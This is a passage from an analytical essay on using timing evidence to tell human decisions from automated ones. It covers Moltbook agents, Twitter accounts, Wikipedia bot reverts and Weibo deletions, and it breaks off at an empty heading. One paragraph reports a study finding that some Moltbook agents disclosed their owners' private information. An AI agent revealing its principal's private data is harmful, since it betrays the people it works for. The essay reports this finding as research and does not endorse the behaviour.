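Li had no agents known to be autonomous or prompted, so the classes needed support from other evidence. Li checked the posts for promotional language and similar signs, and checked the owners' X accounts for details such as whether they had any followers. Neither was related to the CoV. Cramér's V was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

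Li chose these signs because they should also reflect human influence. When they did not match the timing, Li concluded that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of that influence. This is possible, since an owner can have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule. But the same mismatch would appear if the CoV did not measure human influence at all.

The main remaining validation is the interruption of the site. Li reports that after the open database was discovered, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had a CoV above 1.0, compared with 36.9% of all authors. Li concludes that human-controlled agents returned first.

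Elsewhere, Li reports that 47.9% of the authors active in the three days after the restart were autonomous, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and attributes the rise to heartbeat agents resuming before people did. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. The reset affected both kinds of agent, so the theory does not predict which would return first, and Li could have counted either order as confirmation. The comparison figure of 36.9% is also doubtful, because Li's own classification puts 54.8% of authors above a CoV of 1.0. The lower number may come from an earlier, ten-day version of the study.

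A shutdown also changes the CoV. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except for one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.02 and count as human-influenced. Li does not describe removing the gap. Only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown have this gap in their records. If most of the agents that posted in the first six hours were returning, the gap alone could explain much of the 87.7%.

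Other interruptions would have a similar effect, and the results changed greatly with the length of the record. From February 7 to 10, 39.3% of active authors counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Li found that extending the study from ten to fourteen days moved some authors out of the autonomous group. Li took this as a correction because the longer record showed that their timing was irregular, but the irregularity may equally have come from their computers being off.

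It is unclear when the site was closed. Li dates the shutdown from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is nearly 68 hours. If it started a day later, it lasted about 44 hours. Both periods include all of February 2, but Price and colleagues, who also studied Moltbook's first twelve days, collected 7,899 posts and 41,518 comments from that date, far more comments than on any other day in their table. Li's data also contain 101 comments from four accounts on that day. If Moltbook was open on February 2, the six hours that Li examined did not follow a 44-hour shutdown, and the method loses its main support.

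### The busiest agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for longer, from January 27 to March 9, and collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They took the 100 most active agents among those still active in the last two days and measured the regularity of their posts and comments together. Ninety-nine were irregular, with a CoV well above the study's threshold of 0.7. Li's reasoning would imply that people were prompting nearly all of them.

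The short intervals between actions make it very unlikely that people prompted these agents by hand. The median interval was less than four minutes for these agents, and less than one minute for many of them. The busiest had 58,995 actions and a median interval of 0.012 seconds, so the shorter half of its intervals added up to less than six minutes. No person could prompt an agent tens of thousands of times at that speed. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the pattern to bulk jobs, in which a program sends many actions at once and then waits. The pauses between jobs account for the very high CoV.

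Li's method would have missed this evidence because it excludes comments and drops intervals of less than a second, which made up 26.1% of the intervals among the 100 agents. The two studies also sampled very different agents. The 100 busiest accounts on a site are the most likely to run bulk jobs, so their irregularity is weak evidence about an agent that posts five times in two weeks.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the agents followed a Poisson process. They pooled all 545,833 intervals and found far more very short ones than random timing at a single rate would produce. Pooling weakens this result because the combined intervals would also fail the test if each agent acted at random but some were much faster than others. The high CoV of the individual agents is better evidence of bursts.

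The study also reports that half of all first comments came within 55 seconds of the post, and attributes this to automated accounts that are always on. Agents that wake only on a periodic heartbeat could produce the same result. If 1,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, one wakes every 1.8 seconds on average. A new post can then receive a comment within a minute even though each agent checks the site only twice an hour.

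Price and colleagues also tested the 20 most active agents that had been present for at least a day, and found that none spread its activity evenly over the 24 hours. An agent that acts whenever a timer wakes it, day and night, should show a nearly even spread. One agent had an hour entropy of only 0.89 bits, equivalent to steady activity in fewer than two hours of the day. It had also commented in 250 Moltbook communities, which suggests a bulk job run at a set time.

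At the other extreme, an agent with an entropy of 4.56 bits, almost the maximum, also failed the test, but it was active practically around the clock. Price and colleagues suggest that the profiles reflect different schedules, settings and locations, and conclude that public records are not enough to establish whether a person, an agent or a simple script operated an account.

Agents that follow Moltbook's heartbeat download its instructions automatically, so a new version affects them without any action by their owners. When Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat file at the start of March, daily posts fell by half, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. This suggests that the heartbeat triggered much of the posting, although it does not show which agents were responding to it. Any stricter posting limit introduced at the same time would also have restricted agents that people prompted by hand.

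### Why regular and irregular timing differ as evidence

In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of how agents describe their own workings, Lewis (2026) accepts that Li's method provides some information about the population but objects to using it on individual agents. Lewis argues that regular timing can establish that an agent is automated, because hardly anyone would post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person, in Lewis's view, because an automated agent's timing can become irregular in many ways.

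An agent that runs on a schedule can still post at irregular times. A mention from another agent or a signal from another service can wake it between heartbeats. When a site or model provider limits requests, the agent has to wait and try again, which produces a pause and sometimes a burst of activity afterwards. The agent also stops if its owner runs out of paid access to the language model or shuts the laptop it runs on. It may also visit the site on schedule and post nothing.

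A low CoV can be much stronger evidence than a higher one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30% of agents that run by themselves have a CoV below 0.5, compared with 3% of those that people prompt. A low CoV then has a likelihood ratio of 10, while a higher one has a ratio of 70/97, or about 0.7. If half of all agents run by themselves, a low CoV raises the probability that a given agent does so from 50% to 91%, while a higher one lowers it only to 42%. Even a low CoV is weaker evidence when an agent has few posts. If 20% of prompted agents with five posts fall below 0.5 by chance, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5, even if every agent that runs by itself is perfectly regular.

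Irregularly timed records can still contain strong signs of software. Lewis describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Almost half of the intervals between its comments were shorter than five seconds, and two comments of more than 700 characters each appeared less than a millisecond apart. Another agent, void_watcher, answered three comments that were about three minutes old with three different replies, all within 1.1 seconds. Nobody could have typed the replies in that time or prepared them before the comments arrived, so Lewis concludes that the agent wrote them and sent them together.

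These bursts show that software wrote and sent the replies, but not that it acted without being asked. The owner of void_watcher could have seen the three comments and told the agent to answer them. Regular timing shows only that software controlled when the posts appeared. Li concedes that an operator could prompt an agent at fixed intervals. A person may also have written the text in advance, as with any scheduled post.

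The disagreement matters for the first post about consciousness that Li traced, a January 28 post on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li counted the theme as human-seeded because the author's timing was irregular. The author was probably an agent called Dominus, since Lewis cites a post by Dominus with a title about error correction being everywhere. That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was certainly sending its comments. Li and Lewis could both be right, since the owner may have suggested the subject and the agent may then have discussed it for hours without further help.

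Large campaigns are also hard to classify. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments that Li collected up to February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the campaign to a single person running scripts, but admits that the comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against a single operator. If Li is right, a person decided to flood the site and software chose the posts and sent the comments, so neither "autonomous" nor "human-influenced" describes those comments well.

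Li's method also counts some scripted posts as human. In one group, 118 posts used identical text to offer vote trades, and all came from authors in the class with the most irregular timing. The identical text is at least as strong evidence of a script as the irregular timing is of a person.

### Timing combined with other evidence

Two other studies from 2026 relied less on timing. Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents tended to resemble their owners in subject, tone and style. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were also more likely to reveal their owners' private information. Accounts secretly operated by people could distort both results, since an agent's posts will sound like its owner if the owner wrote them.

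To check whether human-operated accounts explained the link between resemblance and disclosure, the researchers used signs of automation, including posting times, as a rough indicator of which accounts people might be operating. The link remained. Timing can be less accurate here than in Li's method, because a few misclassified agents need not change an average over thousands. But if posting times barely distinguish human-operated accounts from the rest, the link would remain even if those accounts had caused it.

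Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do tasks. On February 20 they collected all 303 publicly visible job offers. The site's server gives each account an identifier that depends on how it connects. These identifiers indicate that 204 offers came through the ordinary website and 99 through programming interfaces, including 52 that used an access key for programs and 47 that used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to outside services.

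Posting through a programming interface does not prove that an AI agent acted alone, because a person can use an access key directly or approve each of the agent's steps. An agent can also operate the website through a browser and be missed, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat the 99 offers that came through programming interfaces as a minimum for automated posting. The site's account-type label did not help, because it was "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99.

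Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for three further signs that nobody had posted the offers by hand. Some offers appeared in rapid bursts, some accounts used the same templates, and some offers included addresses that would receive a worker's results for automatic processing. But a person's script could leave all three signs just as easily as an agent pursuing its own plan. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human operator in the two cases that looked most like independent agents, one of which was an account, named after a coding assistant, that posted parts of a larger task.

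## Many people behind one record: pooling, shifts and release schedules

Unlike a personal account, an organization's record can combine the work of many people and several programs. In their study of Twitter, Tavares and Faisal classed such sources separately as managed accounts, which a team runs for a company or public figure. These accounts were active at different hours from personal ones, mainly because the people running them posted at work.

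### Company accounts on Twitter

Tavares and Faisal analyzed about 165,000 tweets from accounts with a known time zone: 86 personal accounts, 91 managed accounts and 67 bots taken from online lists. People with personal accounts tweeted more as the day went on, peaking at 9 p.m. Managed accounts were busiest between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, with a dip at noon that Tavares and Faisal attribute to lunch. Bots either posted at a roughly constant rate around the clock or concentrated their tweets in one or a few hours.

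To find out whether timing alone could identify an account's class, Tavares and Faisal built a naive Bayes classifier. It starts from accounts whose class is known and estimates two distributions for each class, one for the time of day of the tweets and one for the intervals between them. For a new account, it looks up how common each tweet's time and interval are in class c, takes the logarithms and adds them up over all the tweets:

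S_c = Σ [log p_c(time) + log p_c(interval)]

The method assigns the account to the class with the highest score. If 8% of managed tweets but only 4% of personal tweets appeared between 10 and 11 a.m., for example, each tweet in that hour would double the odds that the account was managed. Even small differences add up over several hundred tweets. The method is naive because it treats the time and the interval as independent. It also treats every tweet as independent of the last, so ten tweets from one busy morning count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

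The classifier was trained on 70% of the accounts and tested on the rest. Its accuracy was 84.6% in distinguishing personal from managed accounts and 75.8% when bots were added as a third class. Guessing would give about 50% and 33%. The time of day contributed more than the intervals. In a separate test with all three classes, accuracy was 70.6% with the time of day alone, 54.2% with the intervals alone, and 73.1% with both. Dropping the assumption that time and interval are independent lowered accuracy to 52.7%, probably because there were too few tweets to estimate how often each combination occurs.

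These figures measure how well timing separates companies from individuals, not how well it separates people's work from software's. Tavares and Faisal labeled an account as managed because a large company owned it, and did not establish how much of its output came from scheduling tools. Many of the accounts that Chu and colleagues classified as part human and part automated also belonged to companies. The study had no group of company accounts known to run without people, so the classifier could not learn what such an account looks like.

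The longest intervals separate the classes less well. Tavares and Faisal fitted a power law to them, in which the probability of an interval τ is proportional to τ^(−α), so a lower exponent α means very long intervals are relatively more common. The exponent was 2.38 ± 0.06 for individuals, 2.88 ± 0.16 for managed accounts and 2.71 ± 0.18 for bots. The ranges for managed accounts and bots overlap, so the exponent cannot distinguish a company's team from a program. It also describes only intervals longer than about four and a half days for individuals and managed accounts, and about ten days for bots. Intervals this long are exceptional for an active account. For managed accounts, the power law failed the researchers' own test of fit.

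### How pooling hides bursts

A company's tweets may come from a handful of employees, but an office that decides on loans or job applications can have dozens of reviewers. Each may work in bursts. When their decisions go into one record without names, the others' decisions fill each reviewer's pauses.

Suppose each reviewer in an office decides a case every ten minutes on average, and an observer starts watching at a random moment. The probability that a given reviewer decides a case within a very short time of τ minutes is about τ/10, whether that reviewer works in bursts or at regular intervals. If 50 reviewers work independently, the probability that none of them decides a case in that time is about (1 − τ/10)^50, which is close to e^(−5τ). This is the formula for a Poisson process with five decisions a minute, and it depends only on the reviewers' average rate, not on their individual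 patterns.

Mathematicians call this result the Palm–Khintchine theorem. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives a version with three conditions besides independence. The combined rate must settle at a finite value, each source must contribute a vanishingly small share of the events, and a single source must hardly ever produce two events within the period of interest. The individual sources may otherwise be far from random.

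The theorem describes the limit as the number of sources grows, but an exact rule gives the result for any number. *Exact inter-discharge interval distribution of motor unit firing patterns with gamma model* (Navallas, Porta and Malanda, 2019) applies this rule to electrical signals from muscles. Each source has some probability that an observer who starts at a random moment will see no event for a time τ. Multiplying these probabilities gives the corresponding probability for the combined record, which determines the distribution of its intervals.

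The table below applies the rule to two invented offices. In one, each timer issues a decision exactly every ten minutes, starting at a random time. In the other, 90% of each reviewer's intervals average 2 minutes and 10% average 82 minutes, so the overall average is also ten. The entries are coefficients of variation, for which the Poisson value is 1.

| Sources in the record | Timers | Bursty reviewers |
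|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

A single reviewer is easy to tell from a single timer. With five of each, the reviewers' combined activity still looks bursty, but the timers' already looks fairly irregular. With 50, the burstiness is 0.04 for the reviewers and −0.01 for the timers, and small changes in the workload could easily hide that difference. An outsider who measured a burstiness of about 0 could not tell from it whether reviewers or timers were making the decisions.

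Some offices need many more than 50 sources before their combined activity resembles a Poisson process. In *On the Superposition of Arrival Processes for Voice and Data*, Perros and Onvural (1989) asked how many bursty streams a communications network must merge before engineers can treat the total as Poisson. For a telephone voice source with a coefficient of variation of 4.4, merging about 30 streams brought the coefficient close to 1. But when they simulated a lightly loaded queue fed by the separate streams, the queue needed more than 45 streams to behave as it would with Poisson arrivals, and far more when the sources were burstier. The intervals in the merged stream had about the right spread but were still correlated with each other.

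Autocorrelation, which describes how the rate of events at one moment relates to the rate later, offers another way to look for bursts. *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations* (2007), a paper on nerve cells, shows that adding up independent streams preserves the form of their autocorrelation. The count of events over a long period therefore still reflects the individual patterns. In a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean. For a steady source observed for long enough, the ratio of variance to mean approaches the square of the source's coefficient of variation, and adding more independent sources of the same type leaves the ratio unchanged.

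In an eight-hour day, 50 sources that each decide every ten minutes make about 2,400 decisions. If the timing were random, the daily total would typically vary by about 49. The bursty reviewers' total would vary by about 170, and the timers' total would hardly vary at all. An analyst could distinguish the two offices by their daily totals even though their intervals look almost the same. In a real office, sick leave and changes in the number of applications would also move the totals in either case, so the analyst would need staffing and workload data, which outsiders rarely have. The analyst could also look for the sequence of intervals that the 50 timers would repeat every ten minutes.

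Pooling removes only the variation that is independent between people. If all the reviewers go home at five, the combined record stops at five too. *Maximum entropy temporal networks* (2025) points out that such shared pauses raise the burstiness even of otherwise random events. If the 50 reviewers together produced perfectly random decisions for eight hours and none for the other sixteen, the coefficient of variation over the whole day would be about 33 and the burstiness 0.94. Such a value is evidence of closing hours, but a program that runs only during those hours would also produce it.

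An investigator with access to internal logs can separate the pooled activity, because the logs usually record which employee or program carried out each step. *Business Process Simulation* (2024) describes how to use such logs to estimate the probability that each employee is available at a given time. *Why am I Waiting?* (2022) divides a case's waiting time by cause, such as a more urgent case or an employee who is off duty. It groups delays that the log cannot explain, such as those caused by fatigue or work on another process, under external causes. If cases often wait for a particular reviewer to come back on duty, that reviewer probably performs a step the process needs, although the step may be only a click.

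### Shifts

Night work removes the overnight gap, the most visible sign of human activity. If an office has one eight-hour shift with a steady workload, its hour entropy is 3 bits. With three equally busy shifts, it reaches the maximum of about 4.58 bits, as it would for a program that never stops. Even if the shifts handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the cases, the entropy is 4.49 bits. Activity might still dip briefly when shifts change, but staggered starting times would fill in those dips.

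Shifts can also make an account's activity match the daily rhythm of another time zone. In its 2018 indictment of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media, the US Justice Department alleged that staff worked day and night shifts, had instructions to post at times that suited the relevant US time zone, and were given lists of US holidays. The accounts would then have followed an American daily rhythm, and an analyst could have correctly inferred from it that people wrote the posts but wrongly placed those people in the United States.

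### Release schedules

Deciding and publishing are separate steps, so decisions that people make throughout the day look automated if the system mails them at 2 a.m. Sending a program's overnight decisions at 9 a.m. on working days likewise makes them look human. The gap between the two steps is longer when a company uploads its decisions to a public register days later, as a platform might do with the EU's database of content moderation decisions.

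If release times depend only on when decisions were made, they cannot contain more information about who decided than the decision times did, and they usually contain less. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It still holds if a random delay is added, as long as the delay is unrelated to who decided. No statistical method lets an outsider who sees only the release times get around the limit, because it applies to the data themselves.

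How much information survives depends on the release schedule. In a simple hypothetical case, software makes half of an organization's decisions, evenly around the clock, and people make the other half, evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Each release contains everything decided since the previous one. Before seeing any times, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether software or a person made a given decision, the same as for a coin toss.

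| What the observer sees | Information about who decided (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact time of each decision | 0.46 |
| Releases at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. | 0.46 |
| Releases at noon and midnight | 0.01 |
| One release a day | 0 |

Releases at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. preserve the evidence because they happen to separate working hours from the rest of the day. Everything released at 9 a.m. was decided overnight, and therefore by software. An observer who knows the schedule can be certain of this, but one who doesn't would probably attribute a 9 a.m. email to a person who has just started work. If the releases are at noon and midnight, each includes decisions made both during and outside working hours, so the release times are almost worthless as evidence.

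The limit no longer applies if the release rule depends on who decided, as it partly did in SAP's hiring software until January 2025. Approval steps can have the same effect. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that senior examiners at the US Patent Office can sign off on their own decisions, while junior examiners need a supervisor's approval, which tends to add a delay. If an organization required such approval for decisions by its staff but not by its software, the extra delay could reveal who decided even when the decision times did not. An outsider who suspects such a difference has to learn the release rule before the publication times become useful.

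### Weekends, holidays and deadlines

When many people's activity is pooled into one record, the patterns they share remain after their independent variations average out. Evidence of people is therefore best sought around dates that affect all of them. Everyone in an office may have the same weekends, public holidays and month-end targets. The effects of these dates last for days or weeks, so they can remain visible even if a release schedule delays each decision by a few hours.

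The most extensive measurements concern new drug approvals. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1980 and September 2016, and 4,871 approvals from the EU, several European countries, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014. In the United States, 15.1% of approvals came in December, compared with an average of 7.7% in each other month. In the rest of the sample, 21.1% came in December.

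Approvals also increased toward the end of each month. Cohen and colleagues report 45.5% more US approvals in the period from the 21st onward than in the other ten-day periods, and 50.5% more in the international sample. The last period is only about 4% longer than the others on average. The FDA also approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in an average week outside December, but the agencies in other countries did not. In China, Japan and South Korea, approvals rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but not in the United States or Europe. Japan celebrates the New Year on January 1, so including it probably weakened this result.

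Formal rules do not easily explain these dates. The FDA aims to decide regular applications within 300 days and urgent ones within 180, but these periods start when a company applies and can end at any time of year. The agency reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a yearly quota should have produced a surge then. Cohen and colleagues examined the application dates of some of the US drugs and found no evidence that companies had timed their applications to get a decision in December. They conclude that regulators try to finish pending work before a natural break in the calendar.

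The US figures are better evidence than the international ones of when people made decisions. For the other countries, Cohen and colleagues used the first date a database listed a drug as registered or launched. A launch can come well after an approval, and a company may have its own reasons to launch before the end of the year. Part of the higher December share could therefore come from the release of decisions an agency had made earlier.

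The surge is also hard to see in a short record. The FDA approved about 90 drugs a year in this sample, so an even spread would put about eight in December, while the measured share implies about 14. A count of eight typically varies by nearly three through chance. A single December could easily hide the surge or suggest one that does not exist, so an investigator would need several years of decisions to be confident. An office that makes thousands of decisions a month would show the same proportional surge within a year.

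### Why software can inherit a deadline

A surge of decisions before a deadline does not prove that people made them. If a program decides each application as soon as it arrives, the timing of its decisions will follow the applicants' deadlines, holidays and daily rhythm. If an organization releases decisions only on working days, its record will have gaps on every weekend and public holiday, whether people or a program made the decisions.

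Software can also follow the same deadline as people. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that formal deadlines at the FDA caused approvals to pile up just before them. A program that always takes the case with the nearest due date would produce the same pattern if it had limited capacity and a backlog. So would one that waits until the last permitted day in case more documents arrive. A manager who wants better figures for the year could also have an automated system process an extra batch in late December, so that one person's choice causes a surge of thousands of automated decisions.

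The absence of a surge is equally inconclusive, as a reform at the US Patent Office shows. Examiners must earn a certain number of work credits every two weeks. In earlier work, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners completed nearly half of all first-round reviews on the last day of the two-week period, compared with the 10% expected if reviews were spread evenly over ten working days. In 2011, the office added bonuses and performance scores based on the average number of days that examiners took. The share of reviews completed on the last day promptly fell by about half.

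People decided the applications both before and after the reform, but an outsider who didn't know about the new bonuses might have thought the sudden change came from the introduction of software. Some of the pattern survived. A chart in NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024) still shows clear but smaller spikes every two weeks after the reform. Cohen and colleagues propose rules that could flatten the drug surges in a similar way without replacing any reviewers, such as capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months.

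Changes in the decisions themselves near a deadline may be more informative than their timing. Before the reform, examiners were much more likely to reject an application in the first round if they finished the review on the last day of the period. But these applications were eventually allowed at nearly the same rate as the others. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners who had run out of time issued weak rejections that they could correct in a later round. After the reform, the difference in first-round rejections fell to practically zero.

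The drug approvals show a similar change in quality. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, and the gap was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals came in December. Reports of adverse effects also depend on how many people take a drug, but the pattern remained when Cohen and colleagues accounted for US market size. They found no sign that the December drugs were more novel, a difference that might have made them harder to assess.

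A decline in quality before a deadline is better evidence of human work than a surge in numbers, because a program that applies the same criteria every day should be as thorough on the last afternoon of a quota period as at any other time. It isn't conclusive, because the cases left until the end may be harder. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that examiners might have saved borderline cases for last, and a program that handles simple cases first would leave the difficult ones until the deadline. Software could also be less thorough near a deadline if its designers had limited the computing time per case when the queue was long. To rule out these explanations, an investigator needs to know the outcome and difficulty of each case as well as its date.

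## How fast a decision follows its case: Wikipedia, Weibo and the EU moderation database

A single response time can be evidence of automation if it is too short for a person to have read the case, whereas deadlines become informative only after hundreds of decisions. Response time is also the timing signal closest to the decision itself. Calculating it requires knowing when the case arrived and when it was decided, and few organizations publish both times. Content moderation is an exception because outsiders can often see when a post appeared and when it disappeared.

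A decision's response time depends on when its case is considered to have arrived. If a post stays online for three weeks before a user reports it, and a moderator removes it ten minutes after the report, the response time is either three weeks or ten minutes. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), the median times that large platforms publish in reports required by EU law are measured from when the platform receives a notification, so they leave out the time before it. The time since posting better measures how long the public could see the content. To judge whether a person could have made the decision, an investigator needs the time since the case reached whoever decided it, because only that time was available for reading.

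### Reverts on Wikipedia

Reverting an edit on Wikipedia restores an earlier version of the article and so rejects someone's contribution. The public edit history gives the times of both the edit and the revert. It usually also shows whether a person or a program made the decision, because bots edit from separate accounts that volunteers have approved.

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) used these records to compare bots with people in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. It measured the average time between successive reverts for each pair of editors who reverted each other. This was typically two minutes, 24 hours or one year for pairs of people, and one month for pairs of bots. An investigator who assumed that the faster editors were bots would have misidentified many of these people.

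Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bots were slower. Bots work through articles systematically, and Wikipedia's rules usually make them wait ten seconds between edits, or five seconds for urgent work against vandalism. At ten seconds per edit, a bot needs almost four months to edit a million articles. People can use tools that report changes to chosen articles as they happen, so they can respond almost at once. The study counted users of these tools as human, so it does not show how fast people respond without them. It also leaves out some of the fastest automated decisions, because it covers bots' reverts of other bots but not their reverts of vandalism by people.

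Over the ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times. Tsvetkova and colleagues took reverts as a sign of disagreement and concluded that even bots designed to help the encyclopedia could fight each other for years. But the time between two reverts is a response time only if the later revert was made in response to the earlier one.

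In a replication study, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) found that one bot reverting another seldom meant conflict. They first compiled a better list of bots, identifying 6,522 current and former bot accounts. Of these, 3,993 were missing from the software's lists of accounts with bot rights and appeared only in categories that editors maintain. They then measured the time from a bot's edit to its reversal by another bot in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. In articles, the median was 62 days, and 94% of the reverts were not reciprocated.

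One example concerns a redirect, a page that forwards readers from one title to another. In February 2009, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and less than five hours later a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match the new title. In September, another editor changed the title back, and another bot, DarknessBot, restored the old redirect the same day. Each bot responded within a day to a person renaming the article, so the seven months between the bots' edits reflect the time between two human decisions, even though the usual definition counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot after seven months.

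In a much larger clean-up in March 2013, a bot called Addbot reversed 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. The other bots had added links between language editions, which articles no longer needed because a central database now supplied them. Geiger and Halfaker report that volunteers had discussed and approved the removal in advance. Clean-ups of this kind may explain why the median time to revert on the English Wikipedia rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. The clean-up bots were removing older and older links, so the median is a poor measure of how quickly they worked.

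Geiger and Halfaker measured how common such maintenance was by classifying the reverts according to the comments that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. Redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. They estimate that about 0.5% of all reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts. Conflicts tended to happen quickly, with a peak between minutes and a day after the original edit, while most maintenance came months or years later. Notices that a page was protected from editing often disappeared after exactly 7 or 30 days, because a bot removes them when the protection ends and those are the most common protection periods.

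Speed alone would not have distinguished conflicts from maintenance. Between April 2010 and October 2012, FrescoBot and Mathbot reverted each other 41 times over how to write a link. FrescoBot ran every month or two and Mathbot ran every day, so one responded slowly and the other quickly. Edit comments could also be misleading. A faulty bot described its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting parts of them, and another bot kept repairing the damage, with the two reverting each other 396 times.

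The two studies disagree mainly about what a revert means. Tsvetkova and colleagues also traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and expected the problem to have ended when the central database took over, but they still counted these reverts as disagreement. Both studies had accurate timestamps, but identifying which intervals were response times required knowing what had prompted each edit.

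### Deletions on Weibo

Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, publishes no record of its deletions, so researchers had to detect them as they happened. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, followed about 3,500 users whose posts often disappeared. They began with 25 people found by searching for formerly banned keywords. They then watched others these users often reposted, and added anyone who lost more than five posts.

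From July 2012, Zhu and colleagues requested each user's latest 50 posts once a minute. If a post they had already saved was missing, they requested it directly and read the error message. "Permission denied" meant that Weibo had blocked the post, because users could not produce this message by deleting their own posts. "Post does not exist" could mean that either Weibo or the user had deleted it, so they left these posts out of most of their analysis. They measured a post's lifetime, from creation to disappearance, to within two minutes.

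Weibo deleted 4.5% of the 2.38 million posts collected between July 20 and September 8. It deleted about 5% of these within 8 minutes of posting, almost 30% within half an hour and more than 90% within a day. The most common lifetime of a deleted post was between 5 and 10 minutes, but some lasted a month or more. Users who lost many posts also lost them faster, so Weibo was probably slower to act against the average user than against the users in this sample.

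Zhu and colleagues calculated how many censors Weibo would need to work at this speed without automation. Users published about 70,000 posts a minute. If an efficient censor could read 50 posts a minute, Weibo would need 1,400 censors working at any moment, or 4,200 in three eight-hour shifts. They thought such a staff would be expensive and make many mistakes, and concluded that Weibo must rely heavily on automation.

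The figure of 4,200 assumes that people read every post, so it is an argument against purely human censorship, not an estimate of how many censors Weibo employed. If software picked out one post in ten for a person to check, 420 censors could do the work, and banned posts could disappear just as quickly. The deletion times are compatible with either arrangement, and with software that decided most cases alone.

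Weibo often made one decision to delete several posts. When several users had reposted the same message, Weibo usually removed the reposts together. In 82% of these groups, the standard deviation of the deletion times was less than five minutes. On July 27, between 3:25 and 3:30 a.m., Weibo deleted 44 posts that contained the phrase "37 people". Different users had written them two to five days earlier, and the posts had no pictures or parent posts in common. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Weibo had searched for the phrase. If so, it made one decision for all 44 posts, and their lifetimes differ because users wrote them at different times.

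They also see the hour as strong evidence that moderators work in the early morning. But the record would look the same if someone had added the phrase to a list the previous afternoon and a program had processed it at night.

The speed also varied by topic. Zhu and colleagues found that heavy deletion began less than an hour after the first post in their sample about a sex scandal, but more than 22 days after the first about factories in Dalian that processed corpses. Topics that were popular across Weibo tended to disappear sooner, perhaps because Weibo assigned more resources to them. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have reported these posts more often. The time it takes to notice a topic is weak evidence of how long anyone spends on a single post.

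Weibo's deletions showed mixed signs of working hours. They continued throughout the night, and their number followed users' activity more closely than it followed an office schedule. The median lifetime of deleted posts rose sharply in the morning and fell again by late morning or early afternoon. Zhu and colleagues think the censors were working through posts from the night while new ones arrived. Such a backlog would be good evidence of human review, because a keyword filter should not fall behind overnight.

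However, the researchers grouped the posts by the hour of deletion, which can produce a morning rise in median lifetime without any backlog. Suppose that software deletes half of all banned posts after ten minutes and the other half after eight hours, day and night. At 7 a.m., it deletes few posts from 6:50 a.m., when few users were awake, and many from 11 p.m., when many were, so most are eight hours old. At 3 p.m., it deletes many posts from 2:50 p.m. and few from 7 a.m., so most are ten minutes old. The median lifetime changes from eight hours to ten minutes although the software works at the same speed all day. Grouping the posts by the hour users wrote them would show whether posts from the night waited longer.

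The method also missed every decision that Weibo made before publication. On August 1, 2012, Zhu and colleagues tried to publish posts with sensitive words. Weibo refused one and showed a warning about its content. It accepted another but blamed a delay on data synchronization, and the post appeared more than five hours later. The researchers believe that Weibo held such posts until someone had checked them. Another post appeared to be online when its author viewed it, but other users could not open it.

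A crawler that looks for posts that appear and then vanish cannot detect any of these decisions. Weibo refused the post as soon as the researchers submitted it, so software must have made that decision. The crawler therefore missed some of Weibo's fastest automated decisions, as well as the manual checks of posts that Weibo held back. The peak at 5 to 10 minutes describes only posts that had already passed the filters. Even among published posts, the crawler could miss one that appeared and vanished within seconds, between two requests. It also missed a deletion if the user had since written 50 newer posts.

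### Declared automation in the EU database

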